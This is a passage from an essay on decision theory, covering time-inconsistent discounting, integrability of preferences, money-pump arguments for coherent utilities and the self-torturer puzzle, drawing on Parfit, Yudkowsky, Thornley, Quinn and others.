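Reversals can even come from caring about the future. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that someone who properly looks ahead cares about his overall well-being on later days, not only his enjoyment on those days. Suppose a man's well-being today is today's enjoyment, plus half of tomorrow's well-being, plus a quarter of the next day's, and he calculates each later day's well-being the same way. Over three days, enjoyment on the last day gets a weight of a quarter directly, plus half of a half through tomorrow's well-being. That adds up to one half, the same weight he gives tomorrow's enjoyment. But when tomorrow comes, he will give the last day's enjoyment only half as much weight as that day's. So although he discounts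 well-being at a constant rate, he may plan today to wait for a larger reward on the last day, then tomorrow choose a smaller one he can have at once.

### Equal concern for all times of one's life

We could remove the conflict by giving every day the same weight, a constant factor of 1. We would then prefer the 100 to the 50 on every day of the week. Philosophers call this equal weighting *temporal neutrality*. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, held that "a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good", and that a difference in time alone is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment than another.

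Some concern for the future is hard to reject. Parfit imagines a man in agony that will end for ever in one minute. He can press a button to stop it now, but it will then return within minutes and last another fifty years. If only his present state of mind mattered, he should press the button, which Parfit rightly calls absurd. But the case doesn't show that every moment should count equally, because even someone who discounted the future quite heavily would leave the button alone.

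Thomas Nagel argued for full neutrality in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). On his account, reasons are timeless, so if there will be a reason to bring something about, there is already a reason to promote it. A woman who will need an umbrella this evening has a reason to pack one this morning, even if she has no desire to carry it. The argument convincingly shows that later needs can give us reasons now, but someone who discounts can agree and add that those reasons are weaker.

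The most direct argument against caring less about the further future is that a later pain will hurt just as much when it comes. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls this by far the best objection, but thinks that most people who use it are not entitled to it. He imagines a man called Proximus, who knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and cares less about later pains simply because they are later. Proximus's critic accepts the Self-interest Theory, on which it is irrational for anyone to do what he knows will be worse for himself. The critic gives his own pains more weight than other people's, even though a stranger's toothache hurts as much as his own. Proximus asks why he may not consider when a pain will be felt if the critic may consider who will feel it.

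In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit traces this challenge to Sidgwick, who noticed that one could ask an egoist, "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" Someone deciding what to do asks "What shall I do now?", and Parfit sees no good reason to give special treatment to the "I" but not to the "now". He calls the Self-interest Theory a hybrid because it favors the agent over other people but treats all times equally.

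The critic's natural reply is that a pain next year will hurt *him*, while someone else's pain will not. Parfit answers that this shows only that the difference between people is unlike the difference between times, not that only one of them matters. I think the reply gets its force from a further claim, which Sidgwick accepted, that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental".

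On that view, the parts of one life are connected in a way that separate lives are not, and a person who gives something up today gets the later benefit himself. This is probably the best defence of treating *who* and *when* differently. But it depends on an account of what makes someone the same person over time, and Parfit attacks that account later in the book.

Nagel avoided the challenge by being neutral between people as well as between times. On his early view, a reason to relieve someone's pain is a reason for everyone. This is consistent, but it no longer supports an objective made up of one person's good, because it gives each of us equal reason to promote everyone else's. Nagel later accepted that some reasons apply only to the agent.

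### Present aims and the desires of a lifetime

Parfit prefers the Present-aim Theory, on which people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires. This differs from acting on local wants, because a man's present desires can include a desire for a long and healthy life, which gives him a reason to see a dentist today however little he feels like going. In the version Parfit favours, some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. Equal concern for all the parts of one's life may even be required, but it need not outweigh everything else, so someone who knowingly dies to save several strangers because he cares more about their survival than his own is not irrational.

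Parfit's case against a lifelong objective is strongest when a person's values change. In an example from Nagel, a young man who values spontaneity and risk expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If the objective is to fulfil all the desires of his life, he must give his future values the same weight as his present ones, even though he now thinks the future ones worthless. Parfit points out that if the young man accepts this because he really believes his older self could be wiser, he has already begun to change his mind about those values.

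Past desires are just as much of a problem for neutrality about time. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and his desire did not depend on whether he would keep it. He later lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. An objective that counted every desire of his life equally would give him a strong reason to write poems in middle age, when he no longer wanted to. Most people would say that he could ignore a desire he no longer had. If so, the timing of a desire matters, and a defender of neutrality has to explain why future desires must still count in full.

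These examples don't involve pleasure and pain, which most people care about all their lives. In Parfit's case about pain, a patient wakes in hospital and cannot remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or is due to have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his position would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. If that is reasonable, timing can matter after all. Our inability to change the past doesn't seem to explain this preference, because a prisoner who cannot escape torture this afternoon doesn't feel about it as he would if it had happened yesterday.

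This counts against the principle that timing never matters, but less against temporal neutrality as a guide to action, because an objective has to rank the actions open to an agent, and yesterday's pain is the same whichever one the agent takes.

### Recent arguments about bias towards the near

Many philosophers have held that it is irrational to prefer nearer pleasures but reasonable to prefer that pains be past. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* questions this, partly because the evidence doesn't support the common assumption that the two biases have separate explanations, so that assumption can't justify condemning one and excusing the other.

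Those who defend a bias towards the near often appeal to psychological connection. Memories, beliefs and values fade or change, so a person may have less in common with himself in thirty years than with himself next week, and may reasonably care less about his later self. Podgorski objects that connection and nearness don't always go together. By their reasoning, a student who will spend the next year as a fervent socialist and then return to her old views would have to care more about herself after that year than during it.

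Podgorski also describes a patient, Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and must take a pill that will change his personality and suppress his memories for a day. The operation takes one hour if he has it before the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. It seems clear that he should choose the one-hour operation, but he could have good reason to choose the longer one if a weaker connection to his later self made that self's pain matter less. The philosopher Dale Dorsey compares concern for our near selves to the special concern we have for family and friends. Podgorski doubts the comparison, because we owe our parents for what they did for us, and our future selves have done nothing for us yet.

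Many economists take a middle position, that people may discount the future as much as they like, provided they are dynamically consistent. On this view, the woman who would take 1 unit today over 40,000 next month is rational, but the one who changes her mind on Saturday is not. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* argues that this position is unstable, and that anyone who permits a bias towards the near should also permit a dynamically inconsistent one.

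The usual defence of the economists' position is that inconsistency can leave an agent worse off by every one of its own rankings. Suppose the woman starts with a right to the 50. On Monday she pays a small fee to exchange it for the 100, and on Saturday she pays another to change back. She now has the 50 she started with, less two fees, and on both days she would prefer making neither trade to making both. Podgorski is not sure that this makes her irrational, because she never controls both trades at once. If she did, she would make the first and refuse the second.

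## Trades that each look good and lead back to less

The woman who paid two fees to get back the reward she started with had changed her mind between Monday and Saturday. A man whose tastes stay the same can lose in much the same way in one afternoon.

Suppose he trades in three goods, x, y and z, which might be tea, coffee and money. A little more y is always worth 1 unit of z to him per unit. A little more x is worth 2 − y units of z per unit, where y is the amount of that good he already has. So the more coffee he has, the less he wants tea, but the tea he has makes no difference to how much he wants coffee. He starts with 10 z and nothing else, and a trader makes him four offers:

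| Trade | Worth to him at that moment | z he has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one x for 1.99 z | 2 | 8.01 |
| Buy one y for 0.99 z | 1 | 7.02 |
| Sell the x for 1.01 z | 1 | 8.03 |
| Sell the y for 1.01 z | 1 | 9.04 |

He wanted each of these trades when he made it. He even wanted every small part of each trade, because the value he puts on a good doesn't depend on how much of that good he has. Yet he is back to no x and no y, and he has 0.96 less z. If the trader keeps repeating the offers, the man has 2.32 z left after eight rounds, which is too little for the purchases in a ninth.

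No single ranking of baskets could produce these wants. Each trade took him to a basket he preferred, so a ranking that agreed with his wants would have to put 9.04 z above 10 z, although he wants more z rather than less. A climber on a hill can't have this problem. If she walks in a loop, she finishes at the height where she started, so she can't have gone up at every step. Local wants are *integrable* when they fit together into one global ranking, and the test is whether the agent could lose by going round a loop of trades it wants. (Engineers who reward a learning program step by step have to watch for similar loops.)

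Failing the test leaves the man open to a loss but doesn't guarantee one. The trader bought the x back for about half what he had charged. In a shop with one fixed price for each good, the man would have all his z again whenever he returned to no x and no y. He would even gain if someone offered him the goods in the opposite order, because he would buy y for 0.99 and x for 0.99, then sell the y for 1.01 and the x for 2.01, and finish 1.04 z ahead.

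### Why two goods always fit and three may not

We can write the man's local values as a list, w = (2 − y, 1, 1), for a little more x, y and z. In general, let w = (P, Q, R), where each entry may depend on how much he has of all three goods. The *curl* of w is another list, which records how each value changes as he gets more of the other goods:

curl w = (∂R/∂y − ∂Q/∂z, ∂P/∂z − ∂R/∂x, ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y).

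Here ∂P/∂y is the rate at which P changes as y increases and the other amounts stay the same. If the values vary smoothly, they fit a ranking around any given basket only if

w · curl w = 0

there and at every basket nearby, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pfaffian equation*, Leonhard Euler first obtained this condition in 1755. When it holds, there is a quantity U whose slopes match w after a change of units, which may differ from one basket to another. That quantity is the height of the hill.

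In the man's case, only the value P changes, falling by 1 for each extra unit of y. So curl w = (0, 0, 1), and the condition fails at every basket because w · curl w = 1.

The formula has a simple meaning when z serves as the unit of value, so that R = 1. It then becomes

∂P/∂y − Q ∂P/∂z = ∂Q/∂x − P ∂Q/∂z.

The left side is how fast the value of x changes as the man buys y with z. The right side is how fast the value of y changes as he buys x with z. The two must be equal, but for him they are −1 and 0. If tea also put him off coffee, so that y was worth 2 − x, both sides would be −1. In the trader's loop, he would then pay at most 2 for the x and 1 for the y, and sell the x for at least 1 and the y for at least 2, so he couldn't lose.

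With only two goods, the problem disappears. Without z, the man might value a little x at 2 − y units of y per unit of x. He has one exchange rate at each basket, so he can trade in only one direction without gaining or losing. Following that direction traces a curve of baskets that are equally good to him. Two such curves can't cross, because he would need two exchange rates at the crossing. The curves therefore lie side by side like contour lines on a map, and numbering them in order ranks the baskets. When y is less than 2, the formula x − ln(2 − y) gives his ranking.

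With three goods, the directions in which he neither gains nor loses form a small flat tile at each basket. *How to construct integrating factors* notes that these tiles join up into surfaces only in exceptional cases. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, proves that with three or more goods, the sets of local values that pass the test are "nowhere dense" among all the possible ones. An arbitrarily small change can therefore make values that pass the test fail it.

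This result is less damaging to global objectives than it sounds. If each unit of coffee lowered the value of tea by 0.01 instead of 1, the man would still fail the test, but he could lose at most 0.01 z in each round of the trader's loop. A person's wants might fail the test everywhere and still be so close to a ranking that nobody would bother to exploit the difference. But the result does mean we can't assume that wants from unrelated sources, such as hunger, habit and mood, will happen to fit together exactly.

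### Wants that fit a ranking but miss the best basket

Passing the test guarantees that a global objective exists, but not that following local wants leads to its maximum. Suppose a woman has 10 coins to spend on two goods that cost one coin each. The more she has of either good, the more she values another unit of it. Her wants fit a ranking that scores each basket as x² + y², where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. When she has 5 of each, she values them equally and they cost the same, so no small exchange attracts her. But that basket scores only 50, and 10 units of either good alone would score 100.

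Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, prove that ruling out losing loops does not guarantee even the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B never buys B when she could have afforded A.

Hosoya uses a closely related rule. If someone holding basket A wants to move directly away from basket B, then someone with the same tastes holding B must want to move towards A. The woman with 10 coins breaks this rule. Hosoya considers a consumer who trades at fixed prices and can feel only which small changes would be improvements. He shows that this consumer is sure to find the place to stop, by any method of improvement, if and only if the consumer's values satisfy the rule and allow no losing loops.

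This is the best case for doing without a global objective. A consumer who passes both tests has a ranking, but he never needs to know it, because following his local wants leads him to the best basket he can afford. The result depends on prices being fixed and his tastes not changing while he trades.

### From Volterra's objection to a test on purchases

In his *Manuale di economia politica* of 1906, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto assumed that any consumer's tastes come from a utility function, however many goods there are. A *utility function* gives each basket of goods a number, with higher numbers for preferred baskets. The mathematician Vito Volterra reviewed the book favourably that year, but pointed out that this assumption overlooked the difference between two goods and three. Pareto accepted the criticism within months and published a theory about the order in which people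 consume goods.

If local values measure actual enjoyment, the total can depend on the order in which a person gets the goods. Suppose extra x gives 2 − y units of enjoyment per unit of x, and extra y gives 1 per unit of y. A person who gets one x and then one y gets 2 + 1 = 3 units of enjoyment, but if he gets the y first, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. These values still fit a ranking, because there are only two goods. The total is the same in every order only if the curl itself is zero, which is a stricter requirement than w · curl w = 0.

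Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, argues that Pareto had in mind both the requirement for measurable enjoyment and the requirement for only a ranking, and that critics who called him confused had partly missed this. Suda also credits G. B. Antonelli with clearly stating the condition for a ranking in 1886, twenty years before Volterra's review.

In 1950 the economist Paul Samuelson described a consumer without a ranking. This consumer is indifferent between a first basket and a second, between the second and a third, and between the third and a smaller version of the first. He will accept three exchanges in a row, each for something he considers just as good, and end up with less of everything. Samuelson called such a person "easily cheated". Hosoya shows that anyone whose values allow a losing loop can be cheated in three steps like these.

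Nobody can see a consumer's local values directly, so economists looked for a test that uses only purchases. Let q₁ be the amount of tea someone buys and q₂ the amount of coffee, at prices p₁ and p₂ and with income m. Define

S₁₂ = ∂q₁/∂p₂ + q₂ ∂q₁/∂m.

S₁₂ is the effect on tea purchases of a small rise in the price of coffee, if the buyer gets just enough extra income to afford the old basket. S₂₁ is the effect on coffee purchases of a small rise in the price of tea, with the same compensation. If the buyer chooses according to a ranking, the two effects are equal, and the same holds for every pair of goods. Economists call this the *symmetry condition*. A compensated rise in the price of a good must also never make the buyer purchase more of it.

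Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved the converse in 1971. Under some technical assumptions, if purchases meet both requirements, some utility function generates them. An observer could therefore, in principle, recover a person's global ranking from her purchases alone, even if she could not state it. Their paper, reprinted in Uzawa (1989) as *On the integrability of demand functions*, describes the converse as much more remarkable than the familiar result in the other direction.

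The evidence on whether people meet the condition is inconclusive. In the 1930s the economist Henry Schultz tested it against demand for several commodities, and his results neither refuted nor confirmed it. A related test checks for loops in a list of prices and quantities. Shananin and Tarasov report in *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem* that calculations with market statistics showed violations during large economic upheavals such as the Great Depression.

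Neither result is good evidence about any one person. Market totals combine many people's purchases, and they can fail the test even when each buyer has a consistent ranking. People's incomes and circumstances also change a great deal in a depression, and a person who buys potatoes instead of beef after losing his job may have the same tastes as before.

### Several standards and no common currency

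One reason to expect loops is that people may judge things by several standards that have no common measure. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that no general scale, such as utility or happiness, underlies everyday choices, and that people compare options only by a particular value that matters in the context, called a *covering value*.

Walasek and Brown give the example of a university that must appoint one of two candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62, and students rate her teaching at 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university would choose the first if only research mattered and the second if only teaching did. Walasek and Brown deny that there is a further value called "academic quality" that determines whether 22 points of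 h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

Standards that are each perfectly consistent can produce a loop when someone combines them. Suppose a selector ranks three candidates on research, teaching and administration:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ann | Ben | Cat |
| Teaching | Ben | Cat | Ann |
| Administration | Cat | Ann | Ben |

If she compares two candidates at a time and prefers the one who wins on more standards, she prefers Ann to Ben, Ben to Cat and Cat to Ann. Other rules have this problem too. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that combine several standards' rankings of three or more options, always respect unanimous agreement, and compare any two options only by how the standards order those two. He proved that such a rule can give a consistent ranking in every possible case only if one of the standards decides everything. Walasek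 and Brown conclude that without a common scale, some inconsistency in people's choices is inevitable.

They admit that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, and argue instead that many findings about choice are less puzzling if we assume there isn't one. But people seem able to make some trade-offs. If the first candidate's teaching rating were 6.9 instead of 4, most selectors would probably choose her without much trouble, since the second would be barely better at teaching and far behind in research. So the two standards aren't wholly incomparable, though the selector may have no exact rate for trading one against the other.

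### The argument that losses are a reason to become coherent

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with, even though the agent accepted each trade as an improvement. Many philosophers and some AI researchers see the possibility of such losses as a reason to rank options consistently. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a well-known statement of the argument.

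Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, imagines preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom, and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, so he gets mushroom anyway and has lost a penny. He calls this a "dominated strategy" because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better. He argues that an agent that avoids all such strategies must behave as if it had a consistent set of values.

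His other main example doesn't need anyone to take advantage of the agent. Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved thirty. To avoid waste of this kind, he has to act roughly as if he put the same price on a life in every decision, even if he would never say that a life has a price. (The match is only rough because some options are too large for whatever is left in the budget.)

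This is a good argument that Robert should spend consistently, but he starts with a global objective, which is to save as many lives as possible. The argument doesn't settle whether someone with several separate wants should turn them into one objective.

The pizza loop is also easier to escape than it looks. A customer who could see all three swaps coming would know that they led back to mushroom and cost a penny, so he would refuse the first. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends a version that works against people with foresight. Suppose the customer now has a slice of onion pizza, and the waiter will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as the customer accepts one:

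1. Pay a penny to keep the onion slice.
2. Swap it for pineapple.
3. Swap it for mushroom.

The customer reasons backwards from the third offer. He prefers mushroom to onion, so he would accept it. If he refused the second offer, he would therefore end up with mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he would accept the second offer. If he refused the first, he would therefore end up with pineapple. He prefers onion to pineapple, even if the onion costs him a penny, so he accepts the first offer. He has then paid a penny for a slice he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

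He could save the penny by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to it, even when the third offer was a slice he preferred to his own. Strotz's planners lacked this kind of resolve, which requires a plan for one meal rather than a ranking of everything.

### Whether the loser has a reason to change

Someone with circular preferences might not agree that anything has gone wrong. He dislikes losing the penny, but he sees each swap as an improvement, and he can ask why his taste in pizza should count for less than his dislike of losing money. A critic who counts the penny and ignores the improvements has already assumed that his taste in pizza should give way.

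The problem gets worse if the agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. He will trade $2 for an apple and then trade the apple for $1, without objecting to either trade. By repeating such trades in either direction, he can get from any sum of money to any other without ever feeling worse off. He would therefore judge that making his preferences consistent is no worse than leaving them alone, but he would judge the same of making them even less consistent.

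The best reply appeals to what the agent wants money for. The man who traded tea and coffee can't spend the z he lost on other things he wants, and after eight rounds he can't afford the trader's next two offers. He can care about this without accepting anyone else's standard. But the reply works only if he looks beyond the current trade, and an agent that had only its current want would have no reason to do so. For such an agent, the money pump isn't a mistake by the definition this discussion began with.

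### Preferences with gaps

Another objection is that agents should avoid sure losses but don't need a complete ranking to do so. The selector who can't choose between a candidate with an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 and one with an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7 might be indifferent. If so, even a small improvement, such as raising the first candidate's h-index to 63, should make her prefer that candidate. If she still can't choose, her preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

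A gap like this also seems to allow a losing series of swaps. Suppose she has provisionally chosen the improved first candidate, who has an h-index of 63. Someone suggests the second candidate, and she agrees to switch because she doesn't prefer either. Then someone suggests the original first candidate, with an h-index of 62, and she switches again for the same reason. She has now chosen someone she considers worse than the candidate she started with.

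The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that many claims about sure losses go too far, has a simple remedy, which is that the selector should never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may still switch from the first candidate, who has an h-index of 63, to the second, but she must not then accept the first candidate with an h-index of 62. This rule lets her avoid the loss without deciding how much teaching a given amount of research is worth.

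Gustafsson would object that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. When the last suggestion arrives, the improved candidate is no longer available, and it seems odd for a candidate the selector can't have to determine which of the other two she may choose. Whether it is irrational to choose this way is still disputed. But people often let past choices constrain later ones, as when someone who has turned down a job refuses the same job at lower pay. At least in this example, an agent with a reliable memory can avoid the money pump by following Thornley's rule, without needing a complete ranking.

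The selector did not rank the second candidate highest beforehand, though an observer who saw only her two decisions could describe her as ranking it highest. If the suggestions had come in another order, her choices might have fitted a different ranking.

### How often incoherence costs anything

Money pumps may also be too rare to worry about. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for research on circular preferences and money pumps, reviewed 107 articles, and found no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited this way. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few researchers may have tried to produce one, but it does mean the standard warning about circular preferences has little direct evidence behind it.

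The evidence is better for a related inconsistency, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. In a classic experiment, one bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The other gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. On average the bets are worth almost the same, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the safer bet but asked for more money to give up the riskier one.

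A trader can exploit this. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who prices the risky ticket at $5 and the safe ticket at $3, but would rather have the safe one. The trader sells her the risky ticket for $5, swaps it for the safe one, and buys that back for $3, which leaves her with no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on inconsistencies of this general kind, but only four tested whether people lost anything as a result. In all four, people changed their behaviour or lost less once a trader began to exploit them. In one experiment, a third of choices were inconsistent at first, but that share halved after three rounds of such trading and was below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, all but 2 of 54 people stopped being inconsistent after three rounds. In a third, people were inconsistent about as often as before, but lost 39 per cent less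 each time on average.

These results partly support the money-pump argument. People lost money through inconsistency and seem to have treated the loss as a reason to change. But they only had to adjust how they priced or traded a few bets, which is far from adopting one standard for everything they want. Their feedback was also quick and obvious, whereas someone whose losses come slowly, as in the experiments with two keys, may never notice them. In another study that Arkes and colleagues cite, people played six rounds for real money without a trader to exploit them, and their inconsistency did not decline.

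Arkes and colleagues add that consistent people can make much worse mistakes. Someone who gives a 99 per cent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it does has consistent beliefs. Someone who gives a 99.9 per cent chance that it does and a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't is inconsistent, because the two add up to more than 100 per cent, but she is far closer to the truth. They cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because the South African government doubted that HIV causes AIDS and failed to provide treatment in time.

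### Which ranking to adopt

An agent that decides to become consistent still has to choose among many consistent rankings. There are six ways to rank three pizza toppings without ties, and any of them would have kept Yudkowsky from losing his penny. He acknowledges that the argument does not establish which things to value or how much. If Robert valued saving one ten-year-old as much as saving five seventy-year-olds, he could spend the hospital's money just as consistently as if he counted everyone equally.

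The man who trades tea and coffee has the same problem. He could stop the losing loop by valuing x at 2 whether or not he has any y. He could value it at 1 instead. Or he could keep valuing x at 2 − y and let tea put him off coffee, so that y is worth 1 − x. Each change makes his wants fit a ranking, at least while he has no more than one unit of each good, but they lead to different choices:

| Repair | Buy one x for 1.5 z? | Buy one x and one y together for 2.5 z? |
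|---|---|---|
| x is always worth 2, y is worth 1 | Yes | Yes, since the pair is worth 3 |
| x is always worth 1, y is worth 1 | No | No, since the pair is worth 2 |
| x is worth 2 − y, y is worth 1 − x | Yes | No, since the pair is worth 2 |

The trader can't pump him under any of the three, so the loss doesn't help him choose among them. He would have to work out whether coffee really makes tea less worth having, and whether he had failed to notice that tea does the same to coffee.

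## The self-torturer, who takes acceptable steps to a bad end

The man who traded tea and coffee could see after four trades that he had lost money. Other series of trades go wrong so gradually that no single step looks like a loss, even to someone who knows where the series leads.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel any difference in comfort between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try out any settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting for $10,000, and he can never turn it back.

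Every week, the money seems a good reason to advance. If he always advances, he will reach setting 1,000 after about 19 years, with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

Unlike the volunteers at the two keys, the self-torturer understands how his choices add up, because the free trials let him feel what setting 1,000 is like. His preferences also don't reverse over time. Quinn thought most of us resemble the self-torturer in some way, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) treats the case as an especially clear example of a common predicament, in which repeating an act does significant harm although each act alone does very little.

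### Why no ranking fits both the steps and the total

As with the trades in tea and coffee, a ranking that counted every step as an improvement would have to put setting 1,000 above setting 0. But the man thinks setting 1,000, even with the money, is far worse than setting 0. So either at least one step leaves him worse off, or no ranking fits his preferences.

If we keep the ranking, we have to explain which steps are mistakes and why they seem worth taking. The alternative is to accept all of the man's preferences and give up the ranking, but then we must also deny that he should take every step he prefers, since that would lead him to setting 1,000.

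The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has questioned whether the man makes a mistake at all, since circular preferences may simply lead to a bad result. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), reply that the man also judges the series as a whole. If he had to choose one setting from the entire dial, he would never choose the last.

### A difference he cannot feel

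Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, defend the ranking. They imagine that the man describes his pain each time he tries a setting, as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", for example, and later reads a tally of his answers. The tallies for 0 and 1,000 will be very different, so they must change between some neighbouring settings. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's example, he calls one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and moderately painful 3.7 per cent, while the figures for the next setting are 96 and 4. He then has evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he notices no difference when he turns the dial.

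Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he might care only about how he feels right now. But he has to live with his setting indefinitely. Over forty years, 0.3 percentage points comes to about 44 days of moderate pain instead of slight pain. He might reasonably accept that for $10,000, but it is a real harm.

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If setting 0 causes no discomfort and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then no setting causes discomfort, not even 1,000. They compare the man to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage leave its reading unchanged, but at some point a small increase must move it from 0 to 1.

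They allow that two neighbouring settings might feel the same whenever he compares only those two. His memory of the first might blend into his experience of the second, or the first current might affect how the second feels. But neither would mean that he felt the same at both settings as he moved up the dial.

### Ignoring a small cost a thousand times

The puzzle remains even if every step hurts very slightly more, because $10,000 may still seem well worth such a small increase in pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore think this judgement comes from a shortcut that psychologists have observed in many experiments. People comparing two options often ignore features on which they are similar and base their choice on the other features.

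Suppose an employer scores three applicants. The first gets 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, the second 3 and 4, and the third 4 and 2. The employer ignores differences of 1, and goes by intelligence when two applicants differ by more than that on both. He prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third based on experience, but prefers the third to the first based on intelligence.

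Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually does little harm, but the self-torturer does it at every setting. He treats the pain as equal to that of the previous setting and compares only the money, so he never asks whether $10,000 is worth the extra pain. By setting 1,000, he has ignored a thousand small increases in pain.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that he compare each setting with a distant one instead. He might need $60,000 to be as content at setting 0 as at setting 11, where he has $110,000 and occasional slight discomfort. He might pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 749, where he has $7,490,000 and is always in great pain. Setting 11 therefore ranks above setting 749. If he prices every setting this way, his ranking cannot be circular, because it follows the order of the sums of money.

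The method would help him see that setting 749 is a bad place to stop, but it would help less in choosing between 300 and 301. To judge that step, he would have to price a lifetime of pain to within $10,000. His prices might also change if he compared everything with setting 1,000 instead of 0. Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend that he revisit his conflicting judgements and drop those he trusts least until the rest are consistent. This would give him a ranking, though he may have partly created it rather than discovered it.

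### Single offers and single cigarettes

Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the ranking because it would also apply to isolated offers. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will worsen the pain by too little for him to notice, and they will never repeat the offer. Surely he may accept. But if his pain is already past the point at which a self-torturer with his preferences should stop, a consistent ranking of pain and money requires him to refuse, because the comparison is the same whether or not more offers follow.

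The example is persuasive partly because Barry's pain is mild and the sum is large. A man at setting 300 of Quinn's dial already has $3 million, so it would be less strange for him to refuse another $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman can answer that the payments could grow as he gets richer.

They also consider a smoker who enjoys every cigarette equally. In their example, each one carries an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, so smoking twenty a day for forty years would give him about a 95 per cent chance of cancer. Each decision to smoke involves the same risk and the same pleasure, so on the standard theory of rational choice he should either always smoke or never smoke. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he can rationally smoke a few cigarettes and then stop. That seems right for most people, but this assumes that every cigarette is equally enjoyable. Someone who smokes only at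 weddings probably enjoys each cigarette more than he would if he smoked twenty a day, and a ranking can take that into account.

### Projects with no last necessary step

Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own solution on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Suppose a writer puts down her newspaper and goes back to work, although she would rather read another article. She could have read it and still finished the book. But if she read another article every time she preferred to, she would never finish.

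Someone who wants to buy milk on the way home can pass six of the seven shops on her route, but then she must stop at the seventh. A writer never reaches a point where she must work, because no particular minute of work makes the difference between having a book and not having one.

On their account, the project requires her to do enough work overall. It also permits her to work at a given moment even when she would prefer to do something else, considering that moment alone. If she never finishes, her conduct over the years may be irrational even though no single decision to keep reading was.

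The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and leading a life relatively free of pain. The first rules out refusing every offer, and the second permits him to stop while the pain is still acceptable. He is rational if he stops at such a point with enough money, so he can go wrong by stopping too early or too late. By contrast, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a man with amnesia who thinks each offer is the only one and blames his pain on an accident. This man could accept every offer without being irrational, because he never knows that the offers form a series.

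Their standard applies to whole courses of action. It separates acceptable courses from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the acceptable ones, so it isn't a global objective. The man therefore gets no advice about whether to stop at 25 or 26. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he doesn't need any, just as someone with a memo to write can browse the web for a while and stop in time without calculating the last safe second.

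The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) gives reasons to doubt that people have such projects. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, since less pain is always better, and that it would be strange for a writer to aim for a vague standard of "good enough". If so, dividing outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable leaves out something the self-torturer cares about, and he still has to weigh pain against money.

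### Whether the puzzle is a heap of sand

Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. But if that were always true, we could remove grain after grain and conclude that five grains make a heap. Philosophers call this the *sorites* paradox. Most conclude that one grain must make a difference somewhere, although it is vague where.

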